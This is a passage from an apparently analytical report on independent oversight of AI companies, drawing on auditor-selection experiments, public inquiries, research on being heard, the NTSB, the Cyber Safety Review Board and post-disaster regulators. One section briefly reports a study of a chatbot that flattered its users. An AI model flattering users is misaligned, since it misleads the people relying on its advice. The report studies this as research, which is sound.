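The other remedy is to copy Gujarat by paying auditors from a pooled fund and not letting the developer choose them. The main obstacle is that the rechecks there relied on something a second person could measure. Two competent teams sampling the same chimney should get similar numbers, but competent teams may disagree in good faith about whether a company's safety precautions are adequate. A bonus for agreeing with the second team could then teach the first to guess what it will say. Some parts of an AI audit are easier to recheck. A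 second team can rerun a test of whether a model will help with a cyberattack, or compare a company's incident report with its logs.

Random assignment also needs a supply of qualified auditors. The Gujarat experiment drew on 42 audit firms in its first year, and far fewer organisations can examine an advanced AI model. Each new auditor would have to learn the company's systems from scratch and would be another outsider with access to sensitive material. Duflo and colleagues anticipate the learning problem in financial auditing and suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. They also note that auditors in a market with few firms have more reputation to lose, but they conclude from recent American history that this is not enough to keep reports honest.

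None of these obstacles is a reason to let the developer choose its own auditor. A public body could select an auditor for a three-year term without drawing lots, and pay it from a levy on developers. But the Gujarat experiment is better evidence about the problem than about this solution, which would leave out random assignment and perhaps most of the rechecking.

### Does appointing an inquiry reduce blame?

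An audit can change what a company does, but an operator may want an oversight body mainly for its effect on the public. Political scientists have long suspected British ministers of appointing public inquiries for this reason. Ministers alone decide whether to hold an inquiry, even though they are often responsible for the institutions under scrutiny, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *New report urges overhaul of UK public inquiries system*. The decision depends heavily on media coverage of the crisis and the government's popularity.

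Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2006), in *If They Get It Right*, tested whether appointing an inquiry reduces the blame placed on a minister, in two online experiments with 474 British citizens. All participants read a realistic news story about a medicine that had harmed patients after the health department approved it. In the first experiment, half of them also read that the health minister had appointed a senior judge to investigate. This half held the minister just as responsible as the other participants did.

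In the second experiment, participants also read a verdict on the affair. It either cleared or criticised the department, and came from either the judge's inquiry or a politician. Criticism raised the blame and exoneration lowered it, but the judge's verdict had no detectably greater effect than the same words from a politician. Participants rated how unbiased the verdict was on a ten-point scale, where higher numbers mean more credible.

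| Source of the verdict | Cleared the department | Criticised the department |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's inquiry | 4.13 | 6.22 |
| Politician's speech | 3.85 | 3.77 |

The judge was much more credible than a politician when criticising the government, but barely more credible when clearing it. Sulitzeanu-Kenan calls this "conditional credibility" and sees the same pattern in the Hutton Inquiry, which examined the 2003 death of David Kelly, a British government scientist. Commentators praised Lord Hutton's independence during the inquiry, then ridiculed his report when it largely favoured the government. Voting intentions hardly changed after the report.

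An AI company might therefore gain little from an investigation that clears it, even if the investigators are eminent. It could also have a reason to tolerate some criticism in the report, since that would make the rest more believable. The experiment did not test partial criticism, because each verdict was wholly favourable or wholly critical.

Sulitzeanu-Kenan acknowledges limits to the result. The participants were not a representative sample, though weighting them to match the population made no significant difference. The experiment used only one story, and participants thought the critical verdict described it more accurately. They might have believed an exonerating report about a case in which the government seemed innocent.

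The experiment also measured opinions within minutes. An inquiry can help a minister in other ways, by taking the subject out of the news, blocking rival investigations or delaying the verdict until after an election. Sulitzeanu-Kenan left these effects out because a questionnaire about blame cannot detect them. They may matter more to an AI company than its reputation on the day of the announcement, especially if legislators agree to wait for the findings.

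### Being heard

Co-optation depends on what happens to the critics themselves, not to people who read about an inquiry. Psychologists have studied a closely related effect, which they call "voice". Robert Folger introduced the term to this research in 1977, in an experiment on unfair pay. Some participants could tell the person dividing the money what they thought they deserved, while others could not. Having a say affected how fairly participants felt treated, but the effect depended on whether their pay then improved.

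In 1990, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested whether being heard makes a procedure seem fairer even when it cannot affect the outcome. They gave 179 students a task and a goal for how much of it to complete. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some could give it only afterwards, when it could no longer change anything, and the rest could not comment. The students who spoke afterwards still rated the procedure as fairer than those who had not spoken at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated it fairest, so the prospect of influence mattered too.

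Formal co-optation, in which critics get the appearance of power without the substance, would need something like this effect to work. If people were content only when they got their way, the members of a powerless council would soon become angry. Given such an effect, a company might calm a critic by listening carefully to an objection to a product it has already decided to release. Both the executives and the critic may sincerely believe that the conversation was useful.

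One reason may be that being asked for an opinion makes people feel respected. In *Self Appraisal ‘Voice’ and Perceptions of Justice* (2003), researchers randomly promised participants different amounts of influence over the evaluation of their written work, then asked them to assess it themselves. Participants who felt their views had been appreciated also thought the process was more just. But the researchers did not randomise the feeling of appreciation, so some participants may have felt more appreciated because they already thought the process was just.

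Being heard seems to improve people's opinion of an authority more than their opinion of its decisions. Tom Tyler, Kenneth Rasinski and Kathleen McGraw found in 1985 that the perceived fairness of outcomes explained almost twice as much of people's satisfaction with those outcomes as the perceived fairness of the procedure did. A doctor on an AI company's council might therefore come to see the company as reasonable while still thinking its chatbot is dangerous. Readers of the doctor's articles would see this as a softer tone.

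The calming effect can also fail. In 1979 Folger and colleagues found that voice no longer made people more satisfied with an unfair result once they learned that someone else in their position also thought it unfair. People who repeatedly give their opinion without changing anything may also conclude that the invitation was a sham and become angrier than if nobody had asked, which psychologists call the frustration effect. A council member who stays in touch with outside campaigners should therefore be harder to calm than one who hears only from the company, and a company that ignores its council for long enough may create better-informed opponents.

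Students asked about a work target have little at stake, no followers and no history of public opposition. A researcher who has spent years warning about a technology may be much harder to placate. But council membership can bring status, friendships and access to information, so the pressures on that researcher may also be stronger than any in a laboratory. These experiments make it plausible that a powerless council could calm its members, but they do not show how often this happens or whether the members stop speaking in public.

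### Do ethics boards and audits make people trust AI companies?

A modest search of computer-science preprints from 2023 to 2026 found no randomised test of whether announcing an AI ethics board or an outside audit raises public trust. One may exist in psychology or marketing journals. An ideal test would describe a council with real powers to some participants and a council with none to others, to see whether those powers affected their trust.

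The closest studies concern labels. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, includes a 2023 Swiss study that used interviews and a survey to examine what users think of AI certification labels. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment by Wischnewski and colleagues in which such labels had no effect on trust. One study of seals on shopping websites found that they raised trust, and another found no effect. People may not recognise a seal or know what it stands for, and the same could be true of an ethics board.

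*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 participants and a chatbot that tended to flatter its users. Labels that disclosed the flattery or its effects slightly lowered participants' trust in the chatbot but did little to reduce the influence of its advice. If announcements about oversight work similarly, they could change how much trust people report in surveys without changing how they use the product.

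Repeating the Gujarat trial on AI companies would be hard because only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and even the trial's 473 plants were too few to separate the effects of its four reforms. But a regulator could assign evaluators at random to individual model releases and have a second team rerun some of their tests. Over a few years, this would show whether evaluators report more problems when they are not chosen by the developer.

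## Accident investigation boards: their independence and how often they are heeded

Accident investigation boards have a much longer record than the Gujarat trial, which followed factories for about two years. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has investigated American transport accidents since 1967, recently including crashes of partly automated cars. By September 2024 it had issued 15,555 safety recommendations, according to its *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* (2025). The NTSB cannot make anyone follow them, so its record shows how much an investigator can change with evidence and publicity alone.

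### How the law protects the NTSB

The NTSB began inside the Department of Transportation, which also included the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA regulates airlines and runs air traffic control, so the board belonged to a department it often had to criticise. Congress separated the board from the department in 1974. *Fly By*, by Featherston and Sterman, quotes the law's reasoning that no agency could do this job "unless it is totally separate and independent from any other".

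The president nominates the NTSB's five members and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms, according to the board's *DRAFT FY 2026-2030 Strategic Plan* (2026). No more than three may belong to one party, and the law allows the president to remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump dismissed the vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, before Brown's term ended, and Brown sued. Members may stay after their terms expire until a successor arrives. Thomas Chapman, whose term expired in 2023, was still serving in mid-2025. This rule keeps the board staffed, but members serving past their terms lose their jobs once someone fills the seat.

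Congress gave the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) $145 million for fiscal 2026. Title 49 of the U.S. Code requires the board to send its budget request to Congress and the White House at the same time, and bars other agencies from demanding to approve the request or the board's testimony first. The White House still has some influence. A government-wide hiring freeze, along with retirements and other departures, had cut the NTSB's staff from 445 to 412 by June 2025.

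Section 1113 of the same law lets the board subpoena witnesses and evidence from anywhere in the country. If someone refuses, the board can go to a federal court, which can punish continued refusal as contempt. Under section 1131, the board's investigation usually takes priority over those of other federal agencies, although the FBI takes the lead if the attorney general sees signs of an intentional crime. Other agencies can help gather facts but cannot take part in deciding the accident's probable cause.

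The board must publish its reports free online. If a report takes more than two years, the board must explain the delay to Congress and then report progress every 90 days. It also posts the main evidence from major investigations in a public docket. A company cannot withhold or redact a document simply by calling it a trade secret. The board makes that decision, and it may publish trade secrets to protect health and safety after giving the company notice and a chance to comment.

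The secretary of transportation must answer each NTSB recommendation in writing within 90 days, but private companies have no such duty. The NTSB cannot write rules, impose fines or ground aircraft. It therefore has four of the six powers on the checklist in strong form, only a partial power to require replies, and no veto.

### Manufacturers who investigate their own accidents

The NTSB's aviation office has about 120 staff and ten times as many cases a year. To manage this caseload, the board uses the "party system", inviting organisations that know the aircraft, such as the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union, to join the investigation as parties. Their specialists examine wreckage and records in groups led by NTSB staff. The FAA is always a party. Each party agrees in writing to cooperate and share whatever it finds, as Featherston and Sterman explain. NTSB staff then write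 the analysis without the parties. The board's rules exclude lawyers, insurers and anyone who represents people with claims, so victims' families cannot be parties.

Under this system, investigators ask a manufacturer to help find evidence that could cost it large sums in court. The system's best-known failure concerns TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747 that exploded off Long Island in July 1996, killing all 230 people aboard. The NTSB concluded that fuel vapour had ignited in the centre tank, most likely because of a short circuit. Air-conditioning equipment under the tank had heated it, making the vapour easier to ignite. Boeing had studied this heating in 1980 for the Air Force's version of the 747 but did not give the study to the NTSB until 1999.

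Boeing said the omission was inadvertent because its military side had the study and the people working on the crash did not know about it. Even if that is true, it exposes a weakness in the system, because a large company can sincerely promise to hand over everything without knowing what it has, and an investigator will struggle to subpoena a document that nobody has mentioned.

*Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000), a review the NTSB commissioned from the research institute RAND, found that the party system worked well enough in most cases, but that the risk of lawsuits and tension between the NTSB and the FAA could compromise it. RAND recommended that the NTSB bring in more experts with no stake in the result, such as those from universities and government laboratories, and train its own staff better. It did not propose abolishing the party system.

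Defenders of the party system argue that some of the expertise exists nowhere else. Investigators who excluded Boeing would still have to ask it how it had routed the wiring in a 747. A manufacturer that takes part also learns about a defect early and can warn other airlines before the final report. These are good reasons to let the company explain its product and see results, but they do not justify relying on it to volunteer evidence against itself. RAND's outside experts would be most useful for finding such evidence, since they might know which studies a manufacturer was likely to have done.

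The NTSB can also punish a party that breaks the rules. In 2024, during the NTSB's investigation of a panel that blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737, Boeing gave reporters details that were not yet public. The NTSB cut off Boeing's access to investigative information and barred the company from questioning witnesses at the hearing. An invited investigator at an AI company has no comparable sanction, because the company controls access.

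More recent criticism concerns the NTSB's reliance on the FAA, which often does the work at the scene when the board does not travel. Featherston and Sterman found that between 2015 and 2023 the NTSB did not travel to at least 21.8 percent of fatal aviation accidents in an average year. Covid raised this average, since the board did not travel to 77.3 percent of them in 2020. John Goglia, a former board member, doubts that FAA inspectors can adequately replace NTSB investigators, because they need less investigative experience. Joe Sedor of the NTSB replied that the board never delegates an investigation, and that in one disputed case it lost no information by not traveling. The arrangement is riskiest when the FAA may have contributed to the accident.

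### What an adoption rate measures

The NTSB once reported a success rate of almost 82 percent on more than 12,100 recommendations, according to AVweb's *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues*. The rate appears higher in the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, which lists 113 recommendations closed as acceptable during the year and 12 closed as unacceptable, or 90 percent acceptable.

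That calculation leaves out every recommendation still open, including those where the NTSB has told the recipient that its response is unacceptable. The table gives the figures for some federal agencies.

| Agency | Closed in 2025, acceptable | Closed in 2025, unacceptable | Acceptable share of closures | Still open, response unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration | 9 | 6 | 60% | 60 |
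| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | 5 | 0 | 100% | 62 |
| Federal Railroad Administration | 5 | 0 | 100% | 38 |
| Coast Guard | 9 | 1 | 90% | 11 |
| All transport agencies and the Coast Guard | 36 | 7 | 84% | 197 |

The rate excludes open disputes, so the highway agency scores 100 percent despite having 62 of them. Counting open disputes as failures would lower the FAA's rate from 60 percent to 12 percent, but this would overcorrect, because the disputes built up over many years and the closures happened in one. A fairer method would take all the recommendations issued in a given year and check their outcomes ten years later.

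The size of the NTSB's backlog gives a rough idea of how long its recommendations stay open. When a backlog is fairly steady, the average time an item spends in it equals the number of items divided by the number leaving each year. The NTSB had 1,113 open recommendations in September 2024, and from 2021 to 2025 it closed an average of 188 a year as acceptable, which gives an average of about six years. At the slower pace of 2025, when it closed 125 in all, the average is about nine years. Many simple recommendations close much sooner.

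Simple recommendations also raise the adoption rate. After a train carrying chemicals derailed in Ohio in 2023, the NTSB asked a county emergency agency to update its plans, which it did. The board also asked the federal pipeline regulator to publish a bulletin encouraging companies to adopt safety management systems, and the regulator did so in 2025. Each of these counts as much as a recommendation that every airline install new equipment, so investigators could raise the rate by asking for more bulletins.

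The scorer's incentives also matter. The NTSB judges responses to its own advice, so it has some reason to be generous when it wants to show Congress results. But it does not have to carry out the advice, and its 197 open disputes suggest it is willing to give bad marks. A company that reports how much of its own council's advice it has adopted has a stronger reason to be generous. Meta's Oversight Board also does its own counting, so it is in roughly the same position as the NTSB.

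Adoption rates also exclude changes operators make before they receive a recommendation. The NTSB counted 356 such "safety actions" in 2025. After a light rail vehicle hit the end of the track at a Pennsylvania station, for example, the transit agency worked with investigators and cut the approach speed at such stations from 15 mph to 5. This count also comes from the NTSB itself, and the transit agency might have slowed its trains anyway.

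Other investigators' figures are hard to compare with these. The US Chemical Safety Board, which Congress modelled on the NTSB, investigates explosions and leaks at chemical plants. It has reported closing about 85 percent of its recommendations, but it can close a recommendation because the recipient has refused it. In 2006 it asked the federal workplace safety regulator for a national standard on combustible dust. No standard existed when sugar dust exploded at a Georgia refinery in 2008, killing 14 workers. The regulator began work on a rule in 2009 and dropped it in 2017. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed closing the Chemical Safety Board.

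Britain has no equivalent long-run figure for its public inquiries, because for decades nobody consistently tracked what became of their recommendations. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, counted 68 inquiries between 1990 and 2017 and found that parliamentary committees had fully followed up only six. Ministers have no legal duty to respond to an inquiry's recommendations, though some inquiries have led to major reforms.

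### The Washington collision

On January 29, 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. A working group had earlier recommended moving or removing a helicopter route near the airport after a plane came within 200 feet of a helicopter. The FAA did neither, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. The NTSB later listed the FAA's failure to act on recommendations as part of the probable cause.

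The FAA moved faster after the crash. *Timeline of Actions Since DCA Midair*, published by the FAA, dates the agency's first restrictions on helicopters in the area to January 2025. In March the NTSB issued urgent recommendations, including one to close part of the helicopter route, and the FAA closed it. The NTSB may therefore have extended a change that the crash had already prompted, rather than constrained the FAA by itself.

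The NTSB finished its investigation a year after the crash. It issued 74 findings (75 in a later statement) and 50 recommendations, and put more than 19,000 pages of evidence in the docket (NTSB, 2026). The hardest recommendation to get adopted concerned ADS-B In, equipment that receives position broadcasts from other aircraft and can warn pilots of nearby traffic. Aircraft near busy airports must already broadcast their position using ADS-B Out, but the FAA has never required ADS-B In. The NTSB calculated that ADS-B In would have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before.

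The NTSB had asked for an ADS-B In requirement before the collision, and two bills took up the idea afterward. The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025, but in the House it fell one vote short of the two-thirds it needed under a fast-track procedure. House leaders had their own bill, the ALERT Act. In February 2026 the NTSB wrote to them that it could not support the ALERT Act because many key provisions fell short of its recommendations, and it published a side-by-side comparison.

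The House leaders met the board over several weeks and rewrote the bill. In March the NTSB's *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026) said the new text would require actions that, "when completed", would address its recommendations. The House passed a bill by 396 votes to 10 in April. Evidence of influence is rarely this clear, since there is a dated first draft, a published objection and a changed second draft. But victims' families were also lobbying Congress, and senators were pressing for the same equipment, so the NTSB does not deserve all the credit.

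The FAA and the NTSB disagreed about how much the FAA had done. The FAA told The Air Current that it had fully addressed seven of the recommendations and planned to address more than half by the end of 2027. In July the NTSB's chairwoman complained that the country was "no closer today" to closing many of the safety gaps (Homendy (2026), in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy*). In September the NTSB rated 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable (Shepardson (2026), in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). The NTSB uses that label when an agency disagrees, offers an inadequate alternative or takes too long. The head of the FAA had told Reuters that the agency could act on ADS-B without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers.

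On December 7, 2026, House and Senate committee leaders announced a compromise under the ROTOR Act's name. They expected to attach it to a large year-end package, with a vote likely that week (ABC News, *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms*, 2026). The deal sets a 2031 deadline for ADS-B In (Walsh, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*, 2026). It also narrows the exception that let military aircraft fly near busy airports without broadcasting their position, so that routine and proficiency flights no longer qualify (Senate Commerce Committee, *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT*, 2026).

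The NTSB had asked for ADS-B In on all military aircraft in American airspace, but the compromise exempts special high-security missions. Anyone calculating an adoption rate will have to decide whether the compromise counts as adoption, and whether adoption in 2031 should count as much as adoption in 2026.

### Commissions created in a crisis

Congress took up ADS-B In only after 67 people had died. For *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011), the political scientist Jordan Tama assembled a dataset of temporary American national security commissions and assessed how far each had influenced policy. Here too, commissions created in response to a crisis tended to achieve more, and a narrow mandate also helped.

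Tama argues that a crisis makes politicians want to act but does not settle what they should do. A commission of respected figures from both parties can offer a plan, and if its members agree unanimously, either party can support it without appearing to give in to the other. The commission that investigated the September 11, 2001 attacks fits this account. Its five Republicans and five Democrats published a unanimous report in July 2004, and by December Congress had passed a law creating a director of national intelligence, one of the commission's main proposals.

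An earlier commission, led by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, had much less success at first. In early 2001 it warned of attacks on American soil and proposed a new homeland security agency. The government did little until after September 11, and Congress created the Department of Homeland Security the following year. This suggests that a report can be useful even if nobody acts on it at first, because officials in a hurry often look for an existing plan.

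These results count against the view that governments appoint commissions only to bury a problem. But as with AI councils formed after a scandal, the crisis might have produced some reform anyway. Politicians may also appoint the strongest commissions for problems they already intend to fix. Tama's account is more convincing about the content of reforms, because Congress would not have known from a crisis alone to create a director of national intelligence.

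Temporary commissions also have trouble following up, because they normally dissolve after reporting. The September 11 commissioners instead continued as a privately funded group. In December 2005 they published a report card on the government's progress, with several failing grades.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board was the closest thing to an NTSB for computing. The Department of Homeland Security set it up in 2022 under an executive order from President Biden. Its members were senior officials and outside experts, some of whom worked for technology and security companies. It investigated major hacks and published its findings. It depended on companies to cooperate because it had no subpoena power, which the department asked Congress to grant but did not get.

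This design looked likely to produce lenient reports. The executive order required the board to start with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers reached federal agencies through a software supplier. The board instead studied a flaw in widely used free software, and ProPublica reported in 2024 that it had never investigated SolarWinds. Critics also objected that industry members might have to judge their employers, customers or competitors.

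In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded in its third report, in April 2024, that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that the company's security culture was "inadequate". The board's deputy chair, a Google executive, had stepped aside from the review because of the conflict of interest.

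The board also changed what Microsoft told the public. In September 2023 the company had published a theory of how the hackers got the key. It later told the board that it had no evidence for an important part of the theory, but it did not correct the published account until March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. Microsoft had known about the error for months, so the correction is good evidence that the board constrained the company.

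The report's effect on Microsoft's security is harder to judge. Microsoft started its security programme in November 2023, before the report came out. It expanded the programme in May 2024 and tied part of senior executives' pay to it, and its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every issue in the report. The report may have contributed to the expansion, but a second group of hackers, linked to Russia, had also broken into executives' email after the programme began.

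Microsoft's cooperation shows that a board without subpoena power can sometimes get damaging evidence. The company had reasons to help, since the victims included the government, one of its largest customers, and a refusal would have made news. A firm with fewer government contracts might have declined. The board also had no way to check whether it had seen everything. The NTSB had the same problem with Boeing's study in the TWA investigation, even though it had subpoena power.

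On January 20, 2025, the day President Trump took office, the Department of Homeland Security ended the memberships of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board, citing misuse of resources. The board was still investigating how Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies, and by mid-2025 the department had not appointed new members. Because the order covered every committee, it is weak evidence of retaliation for the board's report on Microsoft. The department could dismiss the members by memo because Congress had never written the board into law.

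## Safety regulators after disasters in oil, nuclear power and aviation

Unlike an accident investigation board, a regulator can write binding rules, refuse a permit or shut a plant down. Governments often reorganise their regulators after a disaster, reasoning that the old arrangement gave the industry too much influence. Examples followed the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the nuclear accidents at Fukushima and Three Mile Island, and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners. In each case, an official inquiry blamed the regulator as well as the company. These four cases show whether each regulator stayed independent after public attention faded, but not how often regulators fail, because no inquiry is held when a regulator prevents a disaster.

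### Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and released about 4.9 million barrels of oil. The federal regulator was the Minerals Management Service (MMS), an Interior Department agency with about 1,600 employees. MMS leased offshore tracts to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and enforced the safety rules.

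President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling to investigate, and it found that the Minerals Management Service (MMS) had given way to the industry for years. Under several administrations, MMS tried to make each company run a documented safety management system. The companies objected, and MMS did not impose the requirement until after the spill. It also proposed to collect more data on accidents, but dropped the plan when the White House budget office accepted the industry's complaints about cost. Companies therefore had no legal duty to report near misses or uncontrolled releases of oil and gas. The United States had the highest reported death rate in offshore drilling among comparable countries but the lowest reported injury rate, which suggests that many injuries went unreported.

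The commission worked for six months without subpoena power and reported in January 2011. It traced the blowout to mistakes by BP and two contractors, Halliburton and Transocean. It listed nine decisions that it said had raised the risk. Seven of them saved time, and MMS had approved one of the nine. MMS's budget for offshore oversight had stayed flat or fallen for twenty years while deepwater production boomed. The commission also thought that MMS's mix of duties had confused its goals and made it easier for outsiders to pressure it.

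### Was the oil regulator captured?

After the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010, many people thought the oil industry had captured its regulator, the Minerals Management Service (MMS). In 2008 Interior's inspector general had reported that MMS employees accepted gifts and trips from oil companies, and that two had sexual relationships with industry contacts. *Captured by Disaster* (Carrigan 2014) observed that MMS looked at first like the clearest recent case of capture, so most commentators tried to explain why it had been captured without first asking whether it had. A popular explanation was that MMS raised money from oil as well as regulating drilling, and so would hesitate to slow drilling down. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar gave this reason for breaking up MMS a month after the explosion.

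Carrigan doubts this explanation. The worst scandals involved a revenue group of about 50 people based in Colorado, while the staff who regulated drilling worked mostly around the Gulf. The two groups were so separate that they struggled to exchange production data. At a seminar described in The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011), Carrigan argued that if either job hindered the other, regulation hindered revenue collection.

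Carrigan attributes the pressure to drill largely to elected politicians and the public. A 1995 law waived the government's royalties on many deepwater leases. In *Reform in Real Time*, Carrigan counted the congressional hearings at which staff of the Minerals Management Service (MMS) testified. From 1982 to 1995, 22 of them dealt substantially with regulation, but only one did over the next 14 years, and it was mainly about drilling on land. Less than three weeks before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, President Obama said that modern oil rigs "generally don't cause spills".

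This evidence clears the revenue collectors more than it clears MMS as a whole. The staff who leased tracts and the staff who policed drilling worked in the same closely knit division, so any conflict between the two jobs remained. Carrigan also argues that Congress would have noticed if revenue collection had been undermining safety, but Carrigan's own count shows that Congress had almost stopped asking about safety.

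The blocked rule on safety management is better evidence of capture than the gifts and parties. The industry opposed a measure that the commission thought the public needed, and MMS gave way. This comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof, which requires showing that the industry intended the shift in policy and helped to cause it. But the companies' role in the delay is hard to separate from that of politicians who wanted more oil anyway, because the companies also lobbied the politicians.

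Conflicting missions probably hurt regulators' performance somewhat. Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail*, compared a broad set of federal agencies and found that regulators with other duties performed worse on average. But Carrigan also found that splitting such an agency can make its performance even worse when its tasks need close coordination.

### What the break-up changed

By October 2011 Interior had divided MMS into three offices. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management handled leasing, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement handled safety, and a third office collected revenue. Carrigan calls the reform largely symbolic. The revenue staff stayed almost intact under a new name. The leasing and safety bureaus still shared a New Orleans office and a computer system, and a task force listed 49 ways they would still depend on each other. One senior official said staff could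 "walk down the hall" to settle problems.

The National Commission wanted a safety agency created by statute, funded by industry fees, and led by a technically qualified director serving a five- or six-year term. Its co-chairmen complained that Interior's new divisions all still reported to the same official, according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*. The House passed a reorganisation bill in July 2010, but it never became law.

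The safety rules changed more than the organisation did. Interior suspended deepwater drilling and did not approve a new deepwater permit until February 2011. New rules required more testing of blowout preventers, the devices meant to seal a runaway well, independent checks of well designs, and the safety management systems that the industry had resisted. In 2013 Interior added a rule that any worker could stop dangerous work. These rules constrained the operators, but they resulted more from the spill than from the break-up of MMS. MMS had begun drafting the safety management rule in 2006, and Carrigan thinks it became mandatory only because of the spill.

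Public attention faded quickly, as Carrigan's figures show.

| Measure | Before the spill | Just after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles mentioning offshore oil or gas in two major newspapers | 20 in March 2010 | Over 200 in May 2010 | Near the earlier level by August 2010 |
| Gallup poll on energy production or the environment | Energy ahead by 7 points, March 2010 | Environment ahead by 16, May 2010 | Energy ahead by 9, March 2011 |
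| Congressional hearings on offshore regulation | 1 in 1996–2009 | 13 in 2010 | 7 in 2011, 3 in 2012 |

By January 2012 Obama was promising to open more than 75 percent of the country's potential offshore oil and gas resources.

Carrigan concludes that because public concern was brief, a symbolic reform had the advantage of satisfying the demand for action without committing the country to a policy it would soon stop wanting. But the Gallup question asked people to choose between energy and the environment in general, and someone who wanted more oil in 2011 might also have wanted a strong inspector on every rig. People also tend to forget rare dangers between disasters, which is a reason to protect a safety regulator from short-term opinion.

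### Fukushima

Until 2012, Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO)'s Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down.

Japan's parliament set up an investigation into the Fukushima accident, separate from the government's. Its ten members included a seismologist, two doctors, two lawyers and a local resident, and they held 900 hours of hearings, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. They concluded in 2012 that the relationship between the regulator and TEPCO amounted to "regulatory capture". Scientific American's *Fukushima Disaster Blame Belongs with Top Leaders at Utilities, Government and Regulators* summarised the finding as long-standing collusion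 that created the conditions for an avoidable accident.

Regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching ground level at the Fukushima Daiichi plant could knock out all its electricity. Years earlier, regulators had told power companies that they didn't need to plan for a long blackout, and had asked the companies to help write the justification. TEPCO fought new rules partly because it feared they would help people who sued it. This evidence comes closer to proving capture than anything known about MMS, because it shows both what the company wanted and how the regulators helped.

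In September 2012 Japan replaced the old agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, attached to the environment ministry. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners to five-year terms with parliament's consent. The law also limited staff transfers back to ministries that promote nuclear power, because officials who expect to return have a reason to please their future bosses.

The decisions of Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority after the Fukushima accident are good evidence that it used its independence to constrain operators, because the companies resisted these decisions and paid heavily for them. In 2013 it issued tougher standards and applied them to existing reactors, and several companies closed old reactors rather than pay for the upgrades. By the end of 2024 only 14 reactors had restarted, compared with the 54 Japan had before the accident. In 2019 the authority refused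 to give companies more time to build backup facilities against terrorist attacks, so Kyushu Electric had to shut a reactor at its Sendai plant the next year. In 2021 it barred TEPCO from running the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant because of security failures, and it kept the ban for more than two years. In 2024 it rejected a restart outright for the first time, because it could not rule out an active fault under a reactor at Tsuruga.

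The regulator also faced political pressure. In 2014 the government did not reappoint Kunihiko Shimazaki, a seismologist whom the industry and some governing-party politicians considered too strict. One of the commissioners it appointed that year was a nuclear engineer who had received money from the industry.

A larger change followed when energy prices rose after Russia invaded Ukraine. Japan's post-accident law had limited reactors to 40 years, with one possible extension of 20. In 2023 the government proposed letting reactors run longer by not counting years they had spent shut down, and giving the decision on operating life to the economy ministry. The authority's commissioners accepted the plan four to one. The dissenter, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, objected that no new scientific finding justified it. Parliament passed the law that year, so 12 years after the accident, the ministry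 that had housed the discredited regulator regained part of the decision. The law also requires the authority to check ageing reactors at least every ten years, so the authority can still stop one it considers unsafe.

### Three Mile Island and inspection by peers

The United States reorganised its nuclear regulation before the accident at Three Mile Island. The Atomic Energy Commission had both promoted and regulated the industry until Congress split it up and gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in 1975. Four years later, a valve stuck open at the Pennsylvania plant. The operators misread the problem and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

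President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. It found that the old promotional attitude had survived inside the NRC despite the agency's new name and separate budget. For example, if the NRC labelled a safety problem "generic", meaning that many plants shared it, no single plant had to solve it before getting a licence. That might have been reasonable with a deadline, but the NRC had no strict procedure for resolving such problems and could put off difficult ones.

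The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, known as the Kemeny Commission, wanted a single administrator to replace the five commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but President Carter kept the five-member structure and strengthened the chairman. The Kemeny Commission also argued that meeting government regulations does not guarantee safety, and that the industry must set and police "its own standards of excellence" as well. The industry took up this proposal, and the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of 1979.

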